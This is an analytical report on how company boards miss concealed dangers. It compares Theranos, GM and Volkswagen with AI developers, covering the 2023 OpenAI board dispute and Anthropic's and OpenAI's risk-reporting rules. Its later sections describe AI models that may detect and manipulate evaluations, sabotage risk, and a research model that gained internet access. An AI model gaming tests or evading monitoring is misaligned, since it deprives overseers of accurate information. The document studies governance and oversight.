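Suppose that 100 of 1,000 large companies are hiding something serious, in line with the estimate for securities fraud. Suppose also that executives control the board's information in all 100 of those companies and in 90 per cent of the other 900. Executives then control the board's information in 910 companies (100 + 810), of which only 11 per cent are hiding something serious. The rate among all 1,000 companies is 10 per cent, so an investor who learns that executives control a board's information can infer almost nothing about whether the company is hiding something.

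The result depends on how common the trait is among companies with nothing to hide. The last column shows the same calculation if only 10 of the 1,000 companies are hiding a problem.

| Share of the other companies with the trait | Chance that a company with the trait is hiding something, if 10% of all companies are | The same, if 1% of all companies are |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 18% | 2.0% |
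| 10% | 53% | 9.2% |
| 1% | 92% | 50% |

Several mechanisms in the table of cases are probably ordinary. Most large companies have escalation thresholds, sign non-disclosure agreements and wait for more data before they alarm anyone. Finding one of these is weak evidence that a company is hiding a danger. Contracts that both sides know to be false, or demonstrations in which a machine only appears to work, must be much rarer among honest companies. They are strong warning signs, but each appeared at only one of the six companies, so a director who looked only for them would miss most problems.

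A trait that predicts little can still be worth changing. GM's $5 million threshold was probably typical of large companies, yet a different rule might have brought the warning to the general counsel in 2013. A trait is useful for predicting concealment only if honest companies lack it, but changing a trait they share can still prevent concealment if the trait helps cause it. A collection of disasters cannot establish that a trait is a cause, because it includes no companies that had the trait and where nothing went wrong.

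Comparing warnings within one company avoids some of this difficulty. GM agreed to recall two other models because they stalled. Only six months later, its engineers began treating the Cobalt's stalls as an inconvenience. GM's general culture was the same in both cases, so it can hardly explain the difference. An obvious difference is that NHTSA had argued with GM for a long time about the other two models, while nobody outside the company was yet pressing it about the Cobalt.

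## What OpenAI's board was and was not told about safety

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". He returned five days later, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats. Lawyers have since questioned most of the main participants under oath, so this is the best-documented dispute over what an AI developer's directors knew.

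The testimony comes from *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now owns a competitor, sued in 2024 over OpenAI's change from a charity into a business. At the trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026, jurors watched recorded depositions of two former directors and a former chief technology officer, and heard Altman testify in person.

At Theranos and GM, employees found dangers that the directors did not hear about. The testimony about OpenAI mostly concerns whether the company carried out its own safety reviews and whether Altman described them accurately.

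### The directors and the Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and later created a business that could take investors' money. The non-profit's directors controlled that business, but their duty was to the non-profit's mission of benefiting humanity. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that she had thought this structure could resist pressure from investors. But the structure depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

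By November 2023, the board had six members. Three were executives: Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The independent directors were McCauley, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora.

A separate body, the Deployment Safety Board, was supposed to review models before release. OpenAI ran it jointly with Microsoft, its largest investor. Its approval was not strong evidence that a model was safe. Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that the reviewers' methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, by Robertson, Lopatto and Field. But directors who learned of a skipped review would at least have known that executives were not following their own rules.

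### What the directors did not hear

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things", and she concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, told the court that the whole board had voiced "extreme concern". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) notes that Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. But she and Toner agree that nobody told them about the release beforehand.

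The omission looks worse now than it did then. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dispute, argued in *The Economist* in 2024 that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for months. The directors had also seen a demonstration of a stronger model, GPT-4, the summer before the launch. This is a reasonable defence of Altman's motives. It also means that whether the directors heard about a launch depended on executives correctly guessing its importance, much as GM's general counsel heard only about cases that lawyers expected to be expensive.

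The dispute over GPT-4's features is more serious because it concerns what Altman told the board about a safety review. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises the account in a book by *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

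McCauley's deposition partly supports Hagey's account, which is not sworn evidence. Heath reports in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* that when a lawyer asked McCauley whether Altman's statement about the three additions was one of the incidents behind his dismissal, she answered, "Yes, that was a factor." Her answer confirms that the statement influenced her vote, but it does not prove that Altman knew the statement was false when he made it, since he could have misunderstood which additions had passed.

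Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified about a test in India. Microsoft had made GPT-4 available there through its search engine, Bing, before the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. McCauley confirmed that Altman had not told the directors about the test.

The directors heard about it from an employee instead. A *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted by the commentator Zvi in *OpenAI #16*, reports that the employee took McCauley aside after a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had just spent hours briefing the directors without mentioning it. Microsoft ran the test, so it matters a good deal when Altman himself found out, and McCauley's answer does not settle that.

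The directors learned about Altman's financial interests by accident too. Toner testified that people at a dinner asked D'Angelo about the structure of OpenAI's start-up fund. D'Angelo emailed Altman and the board to find out, and the directors discovered that Altman owned the fund, although he was supposed to have no financial interest in OpenAI.

| Matter | What the independent directors did not know | How they found out |
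|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | That OpenAI was about to release it | Toner saw screenshots on Twitter |
| GPT-4 additions | That two of the three lacked approval, according to Hagey | Toner learned it later |
| GPT-4 in India | That Microsoft had released it before the review | An employee told McCauley |
| Start-up fund | That Altman owned it | D'Angelo followed up questions from a dinner |
| GPT-4 Turbo | That Altman had allegedly misreported legal advice to a colleague | Sutskever sent them screenshots |

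### What Altman allegedly told another executive

The last row of the table concerns a conversation between executives. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she replied "No", according to Peters in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*.

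Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, the head of the legal department, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". She called this a "misalignment", according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. The article identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

If Murati is right, Altman misled a colleague about a lawyer's advice, which could have let a model skip its review. This would resemble GM staff keeping the airbag inquiry outside the formal recall process. It would not show that he misled the board, but the directors could reasonably worry that he would mislead them too.

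Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked David Schizer, an expert on non-profit organisations, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that it needed none. Schizer, whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. That is a sensible standard for a board whose mission includes safety, but Molo's assumption went further than the evidence and may be wrong. TokenFeed, an AI news site, reported that Murati made sure the model went through the review anyway.

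### A memo based on one main source

As chief scientist and a director, Sutskever had a direct route to the board that few employees have, but he still waited. In *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* (October 2025), he said that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several others left in quick succession. Some employees in the interviews about silence at work had kept quiet for a similar reason.

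In 2023 Sutskever raised his concerns with Toner, and the independent directors asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent the three of them a 52-page memo in a disappearing email. The memo began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He did not tell Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make them [the directors' discussions] disappear". Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported from the trial that he had collected evidence for about a year. But his deposition suggests that he spent the year thinking about removing Altman and gathered the screenshots only when the directors asked.

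Murati supplied most or all of the screenshots, as well as the story about GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever did not check the story with Kwon, and he testified that he did not know whether the model had gone through the Deployment Safety Board or whether Altman had wanted it to. The memo also claimed that Altman's previous employer, the start-up investor Y Combinator, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it.

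When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever why he had not spoken to the people named in the memo, he said, "It didn't occur to me." A former Theranos director gave the same explanation for not following up the newspaper reports. OpenAI's directors failed to test the accusations against their chief executive, just as Theranos's directors had failed to test reassurances from theirs. Sutskever did not withdraw his criticism, but said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

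The directors had a reason to ask few questions, because anyone they asked might have told Altman about the inquiry. The lawyer's questions identified at least six people who might have confirmed parts of the memo. If the directors had spoken to all six, and each had a 10 per cent chance of telling Altman, the chance that he would hear about the inquiry was 47 per cent (1 − 0.9⁶). A board that expected him to block the inquiry might not have accepted that risk. But the directors could have spoken only to Kwon, the best witness to what the lawyers had said about GPT-4 Turbo, at a risk of 10 per cent on the same assumption.

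Sutskever had little financial reason to attack OpenAI. According to Heath, Sutskever held about $4 billion of vested shares when the board dismissed Altman. Sutskever testified that he still had a stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. But he and Murati had both since founded their own AI companies.

### The case for Altman

Altman told the jury that he disagreed with testimony portraying him as dishonest, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). When Molo asked whether people he had done business with had called him a liar, Altman replied that he had heard people say that (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). These were general denials, and neither report describes him responding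 to the claims about India or GPT-4's features.

Murati was the source of much of the case against Altman, but she did not want him to go. Field reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that she testified her concerns were "completely management related". She accused him of saying one thing to one person and the opposite to another, and of telling people what they wanted to hear.

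Some of the incidents may have a less sinister explanation, the mum effect, which is people's reluctance to pass on bad news. A chief executive who dislikes confrontation might tell directors that a review had gone well simply to get through the meeting. The directors would be misinformed even if the executive had no plan to hide a danger.

More than 750 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned, and Murati was the first to sign their letter. The letter is a poor guide to his candour, because most of those who signed it had not seen the evidence. Sutskever signed because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed. Campbell signed too, and testified that she feared her colleagues would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. Employees also had a lot of money at stake, since Lightcap estimated that buying out their shares would cost at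 least $25 billion.

The directors gave staff further reasons to distrust them. According to Sutskever's testimony, executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. That weekend, the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI employees. Sutskever opposed the merger and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. OpenAI's lawyer hinted at a motive for the dismissal by asking about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation with personal ties to Anthropic's leaders. But the merger talks began only after the dismissal and soon ended.

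Altman's wish to remove Toner from the board was not obviously improper either. In October 2023 she had published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported asking her to leave. The directors complained instead that Altman had misrepresented McCauley as saying that Toner should obviously go, and McCauley would have known whether she had said so.

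### The WilmerHale review

After Altman's return, Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In its March 2024 summary, OpenAI attributed his dismissal to a breakdown of trust between him and the old board. It said that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that his conduct had not required them to dismiss him.

When Toner repeated her criticisms in public two months later, OpenAI quoted the review's conclusion that the decision "was not based on concerns regarding product safety or security", according to Fortune (2024). That conclusion is hard to reconcile with McCauley's deposition, in which she confirmed six incidents that contributed to the dismissal. Four of them concerned the release of ChatGPT or safety reviews of other models.

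Both accounts can be accurate. The directors argued that they could not trust what Altman told them, including some of what he said about safety. They do not appear to have argued that a particular product was too dangerous. A reader of OpenAI's statement could easily conclude that safety played no part, but McCauley's testimony contradicts that.

The review is hard to judge because, according to Tech Brew, it produced no written report. Nobody outside OpenAI can check WilmerHale's work against other records, as critics could with Valukas's published report on GM. Even who heard the findings is disputed. According to the *New Yorker* passages that Zvi quotes, Altman believed that every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing, but an unnamed person called that a lie.

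Witnesses also disagreed about the people in charge of the investigation. McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial, partly because Altman had earlier proposed him as a director and, as she recalled, Taylor himself had raised concerns about having known Altman for a long time. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, knew of no reason to question Taylor's or Summers's independence, but said he was too far removed from the investigation to assess it.

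### What the verdict left open

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took about two hours to reject Musk's claims. Fortune (2026) reported that they found the lawsuit too late and did not rule on its merits. Musk had three years to bring a claim, and OpenAI argued he could not rely on harm from before August 2021, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

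The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

The jurors therefore did not decide whether Altman had misled his directors. They might not have done so even if Musk had sued in time, because his case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. The board dispute mattered mainly as evidence of how far to trust Altman. The verdict neither clears him nor supports the former directors, so the testimony has to be assessed separately.

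### Which explanation fits

The explanation that information gets lost as it moves up through management fits OpenAI least well. McCauley learned the news about India in a single conversation. Murati found out that Kwon's account differed from Altman's just by asking Kwon, and one of Altman's main critics was already a director. The information was close to the independent directors, but it rarely reached them through Altman.

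The board's own habits explain part of the ChatGPT episode. Toner had grown used to hearing little, and the directors could have required notice of every release. But the board was more attentive than Blue Bell's, which barely discussed safety. D'Angelo pursued the question about the fund, and Toner found out what the safety committee had actually approved. Toner thought D'Angelo had become more active after seeing GPT-4, and that this was why Altman proposed in April 2023 that D'Angelo leave the board. Altman cited a conflict of interest, because D'Angelo's company, Quora, sold access to competitors' models.

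There is also some evidence of commercial pressure. In a 2022 document addressed to Altman, Murati wrote that OpenAI's top goal was $100 million in revenue and that, in Altman's view, "it didn't matter how we got to this number". Musk's lawyers wrote in a court filing that Microsoft had made its next $10 billion investment conditional on that figure. The revenue goal resembles Volkswagen's sales target, but none of the testimony described here connects it with a skipped safety review.

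Deception fits the OpenAI case best overall, although the evidence is much weaker than at Theranos. Holmes's slides and messages prove what she knew and what she told her directors. The public case against Altman rests mainly on other people's memories of what he said, and on their belief that he knew it was false. Toner has said that Altman had an innocent-sounding explanation for each incident, but that the directors eventually could no longer believe him (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

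Four incidents do not prove deliberate concealment, because they may share a cause. A chief executive who is careless with details, or who tells people what they want to hear, could produce all four without intending to hide anything. If each incident had an even chance of being innocent, the chance that all four were innocent would be about 6 per cent (0.5⁴), but only if the incidents were independent.

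The board's ability to check what Altman said mattered more than his intentions. If the Deployment Safety Board had sent its decisions directly to the directors, they would have known at once which GPT-4 features it had approved.

### Why the power to dismiss was not enough

Altman did not have the extra voting power that protected Holmes. Four of the six directors signed the document that dismissed him, as they were legally entitled to do. Yet he got his job back, and most of those four lost their seats. Kalanick, by contrast, lost his job at Uber despite his powers as a founder.

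The difference was who would support the board. Uber's investors wanted Kalanick out, while Microsoft wanted Altman back. Microsoft offered to hire every OpenAI employee, so staff could threaten to leave together without risking unemployment. The directors had the power to dismiss Altman, but they could not run the company without its researchers.

The directors also failed to explain their decision. Their public statement gave no examples, and Murati, whom they had made interim chief executive, did not tell her staff that her own complaints had influenced it. According to Toner, Murati wanted the board to justify the decision before she would back it, and did not realize how much her own position would influence the outcome. Murati testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Both may be right, because the directors had relied on her evidence in secret and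 so needed her help to defend the decision in public.

Sutskever's testimony suggests that a better-prepared board might have had a better chance of removing Altman, even though his staff and main investor wanted him to stay. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience. They could have required the Deployment Safety Board's records, or hired a law firm before the vote instead of leaving that to their successors. Either step would have checked the memo's claims and might have given the directors findings to show employees. Neither would have guaranteed success, especially if Altman had learned of the inquiry during it.

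The outcome may also have made later warnings less likely to reach directors. Toner and McCauley left the board, Sutskever lost his seat, and both he and Murati left the company in 2024. An employee who considered going to the board after that would know that the last people who tried had left. Campbell testified that she was also concerned that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced, which would make it harder for them to judge any warning they received.

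## What the cases predict for AI developers' boards

OpenAI has since given some of its directors the power to stop a release. That power would not have helped Helen Toner in 2022, because she learned about ChatGPT from Twitter after it was out. Directors at OpenAI and its competitors now depend on rules, most of which the companies have written since then, and the earlier cases suggest where those rules are likely to fail.

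### Who chooses the directors and who informs them

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26 per cent of the company and can appoint and remove all of its directors. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

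Normally, however, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model, and Sam Altman or a designated substitute, not the committee, then decides whether it is safe to release. In 2024, OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* promised the committee "regular reports" on current and future models and the full board "periodic briefings", terms that set no deadline.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three, but the founders hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the general vote, so in practice they choose those three (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). The chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a director, and his sister Daniela, the president, chairs the board (Anthropic, *Form S-1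 Registration Statement*, 2026).

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model. They then "promptly" send their decision, the report and any internal criticism to the board and the trust. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement that executives defer to the board on such decisions.

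Google and Meta have kept these decisions further from their directors. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework, plans for a model that reached a danger threshold went to internal councils. Under Meta's framework of the same year, a leadership team decided whether to release a model. No public rule appears to require anyone to report a dangerous model to the directors of Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta or SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026.

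Since its listing, Anthropic has also had duties to investors. Listed American companies must publish quarterly and annual accounts, report certain major events within four business days and describe each year how the board oversees risk. Those events do not include discovering a dangerous capability. Anthropic would have to disclose one mainly if silence made its other statements misleading. For a serious cyberattack on the company, the four days start only when the company decides that the incident is material. American carmakers' deadline for reporting a safety defect has the same weakness.

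### Ratings just below the line

GM classified stalling as a "convenience" problem, and that classification determined which rules applied. An AI developer's rating of a model's capabilities can likewise determine how strictly the model is reviewed, so one would expect pressure to rate models just below any threshold that triggers a stricter review.

Anthropic's policy requires the company to commission an outside review if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would consider important. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust can each decide that too much is missing. This is a sensible safeguard, but the review also depends on Anthropic's own conclusion that the model is highly capable. A model counts as highly capable if it can replace all of the company's research scientists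 and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of AI. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, calls this "a very high bar".

It is also hard to measure. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, which multiplies the effective scale of training by 9. Doubling the pace would mean two years of progress in one, or a factor of 81 (9 × 9). Somebody has to estimate how much of the increase would have happened without AI's help, and people who want to release a model could settle on a convenient estimate in good faith.

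In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it rewrote the policy, and the threshold in the current version is much higher.

Anthropic had loosened its rules before. In 2024 it reported that it had finished some evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the deadline to six months. In May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by a security standard, eight days before it released its first model under that standard.

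These changes fit the prediction, but each has a plausible innocent explanation. Anthropic said the longer interval would prevent rushed tests. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though the model had not crossed the threshold, and it now publishes Risk Reports whether or not a model crosses one. Anthropic disclosed all of these changes itself, whereas GM's engineers never told the directors how they had classified the stalls.

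A director could check whether scores near a threshold fall below it more often than chance would predict. Suppose ten models score close to a threshold, and an unbiased rater would be equally likely to put each one above or below it. The chance that nine or more would fall below is about 1 per cent (11 ÷ 1,024). A result like that would not prove bias, since a company might have an honest reason to stop improving a model just before it becomes dangerous, but it would justify asking a second team to rate the models without knowing what depended on the answer. Outsiders cannot make this check because no developer has published enough comparable scores.

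Some recent risk ratings have gone up. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that its models might tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low" (SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026)). This is only modest evidence of candour, because the new rating did not by itself require an outside review or a board vote.

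OpenAI's case is stronger. As its models reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, it introduced safety monitoring that adds about 20 per cent to the computing power it needs during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. But OpenAI did so after a security incident involving another company. GM, too, had treated stalling as dangerous in the models its regulator was asking about. The prediction is therefore best tested on problems that nobody outside a developer has noticed.

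### Decisions first, reports afterwards

Anthropic's board and trust have to approve a Risk Report themselves only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the dangers that other companies' models already create. It makes sense to require more approval for such an uncomfortable argument, but the rule gives executives a reason to argue that the risk is low rather than high but unavoidable, because they can then approve the report themselves.

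If this incentive works as expected, Anthropic's reports will keep finding that risks are low in absolute terms even when the evidence weakens. Two reviews by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, are relevant here. In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from a model that automated research. METR did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported the claim.

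In October METR reviewed a different part of the next report, in which Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Misalignment means a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the rating was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

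As predicted, both reviews describe conclusions that go further than the evidence for them. They do not show that executives wanted to avoid a board vote, because optimism or the ordinary difficulty of proving that something is safe would produce the same pattern. A marginal-risk argument that appeared in drafts but was dropped from the final version would be better evidence of that motive. Directors, unlike outsiders, can ask for the drafts.

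The reporting rules also allow delay. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Until staff reach that conclusion, they face no deadline, and the model might not appear in a report for several months. GM's employees spent about twenty months trying to understand the airbag failures fully before the company reported them. A similar delay at an AI developer would appear as a long gap between the first worrying result and the formal finding. The trust is somewhat better protected from such delays than the board, because Anthropic has had to brief it regularly since April 2026.

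For 11 months, Anthropic's filters for requests about biological weapons were off for conversations between its models and its contractors, which came to 133 million exchanges (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Anthropic disclosed the lapse in August and also downgraded the verdict it had given in its February report. If executives followed the policy, the board and the trust had received the February report, so they probably had too favourable a picture for some months. Since Anthropic published the lapse itself, the disclosure fits a loss of information on the way up to the board better than deception.

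OpenAI requires its staff to respond quickly to warnings during training. In August 2026 it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), its new monitoring tools are meant to alert safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes the same procedure for likely breaches of critical security boundaries.

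OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Its November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, added that OpenAI could now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and that a model must pass one review before staff can use it and another before the public can.

No public account appears to show when OpenAI's directors or its safety committee heard about either pause. They may have heard within the hour, but the published times measure only how quickly staff learn of a problem and act on it. To check whether news also reaches the committee quickly, a director would need a log of the date of each incident and the date someone told the committee.

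### Products that can recognise a test

Volkswagen's cars passed the official emissions test because their software recognised it. AI models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic acknowledged in the limitations section of its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models might be aware of evaluations more often than it believes. The company also warns in its policy that models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

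Volkswagen's engineers deliberately designed their software to recognise tests, whereas a model could learn to do so without anyone intending it. Honest employees could then give honest directors a favourable test result that was wrong. None of the four explanations quite covers this, because nobody in the company would know the truth. Loss on the way up comes closest, but here the information would be lost before anyone wrote the first report.

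Anthropic expects the difficulty to grow. It anticipates that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind its risk assessments, and that readers will then have to consider whether a model has manipulated the evidence. A board that received such an assessment would depend on the company's AI systems for information about the risks of those systems.

The way to check is to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, much as the West Virginia researchers did when they drove Volkswagens on public roads. Outsiders can do this only with models available to the public, but Anthropic expects the risk of sabotage to arise first inside AI companies. In August it was already using Model 2, which was more capable than any model it had released, to write software and automate engineering. For such models, directors have to rely on the developer's own monitoring.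 In its October review, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version.

That gap also lets an executive withhold an expert's findings, as Travis Kalanick allegedly did with the report on Otto. Anthropic has reduced this risk considerably. Outside reviewers see non-public material, the trust approves the choice of reviewers, and the reviewers can publish their criticism if they protect confidential information. METR (2026) published both its original review of the February report and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, and expected Anthropic to revise its own report accordingly. Anyone can compare these versions. It would be a warning sign if a reviewer's objections disappeared between drafts, or if the company did not invite a critical reviewer back.

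The other mechanisms lead to less specific predictions.

| Mechanism | Condition in late 2026 | What a director or outsider might see |
|---|---|---|
| Handling outside the formal process | Developers' staff use models before the public can | Models that first appear in a safety report months after staff began to rely on them |
| Control of who speaks to directors | Anthropic's president chairs its board; many of OpenAI's directors sit on both boards | Safety staff who meet directors only with an executive present |
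| Legal confidentiality | Developers keep training methods and security details secret | Redactions that an outside reviewer considers important |
| Penalties for speaking | Few companies employ people to work on the most advanced models | Safety staff who leave soon after a disagreement |

Companies with nothing to hide also redact documents and lose staff, so any one of these signs would be weak evidence.

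### Founders, trustees and specialists

Uber's experience suggests that founder control affects what directors can do about bad news more than whether they hear it. The AI developers differ widely in how much control their founders have.

| Company | Founders with power over the board | Seats they can fill |
|---|---|---|
| Theranos, from 2014 | Elizabeth Holmes | All |
| Uber, from June 2016 | Travis Kalanick | 3 of 11 alone, 8 with allies |
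| Anthropic | Seven co-founders | 3 of 7 |
| OpenAI | None | None |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | All, if they vote together |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | All |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | All |

If directors at Meta or SpaceX learned of a dangerous model and the founder disagreed with them, they would be in much the same position as the Theranos board after 2014. Directors who want to stay on the board have a reason not to insist on answers, whether or not the founder is deceiving them. Visible signs of this problem would include directors leaving after a dispute about safety, or a board never publicly disagreeing with its founder about a release.

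Anthropic's founders cannot replace the board majority that the trust elects. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the filing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), that the founders can still overrule the trust if employees support them. OpenAI's staff reversed their board's decision in 2023 without a formal vote. Anthropic's employees hold a special class of shares that can vote on limited matters, so a dispute there could also depend on what the staff believed and how much they had heard.

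The trust's independence depends on who serves on it. The founders helped select the first trustees, which Frazier called "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Existing trustees now choose new ones for renewable one-year terms. In August 2026 one of the trustees, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. But if several trustees made the same move, those who remained would have a reason to stay on good terms with the executives they help oversee.

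OpenAI has more AI specialists among its overseers than Anthropic does. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, is a professor of machine learning and sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, known for his work on AI alignment, joined that board in September 2026 and can attend the company's board meetings but cannot vote at them. Either of them could probably tell a thorough evaluation from a superficial one. Anthropic's four trustees are a physicist, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and the heads of a health charity and a security think tank. Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

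The contrast is less sharp than it looks. Anthropic's chief executive is an AI researcher, but a board needs expertise mainly to check what he tells it. Vas Narasimhan, whose appointment gave trust-appointed directors a majority, has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines (Anthropic). He should recognise when a test of a drug or a model is too weak to support its conclusion. Another director, Chris Liddell, has mostly worked in business and government (Anthropic).

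At Theranos, access mattered more than expertise. The trust can get access because, since April 2026, it has been able to demand an outside review of all or part of any Risk Report. If trustees used this power when a report looked reassuring, and not only after an incident, that would be good evidence that they test what executives tell them. Their commentary in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year, could also make a disagreement public.

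### Reasons to expect the same failures

Competition is the main reason to draw the parallel. Volkswagen's managers rigged emissions tests because they thought an engine that could pass without cheating would not sell, and an AI developer that delays a model may lose customers and researchers to a competitor that does not. Anthropic used this argument when it rewrote its policy in February. The old version committed it to reducing the risks from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other companies did. The company now thinks that one developer pausing while others went ahead "could result in a world that is less safe", so it no longer promises to meet on its own the recommendations it makes for the industry.

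The reasoning may well be correct, but an executive at any leading developer could use it to justify almost any release, and directors would struggle to rebut it because they cannot see what competitors are doing. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring executives who rely on the argument to describe the competition and get approval from both the board and the trust.

Anthropic's spending commitments add to the pressure. According to Zinner, they total about $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, the company expects to lose to its competitors unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI.

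But Anthropic's cash would last much longer than Theranos's. Theranos had enough for about two months when Holmes was misleading her board. Anthropic kept about $117 billion from its share sales, which would cover payments at next year's rate for about twenty months even with no revenue. Executives with that much time have less reason to hide a problem, though they still have to justify the spending to shareholders.

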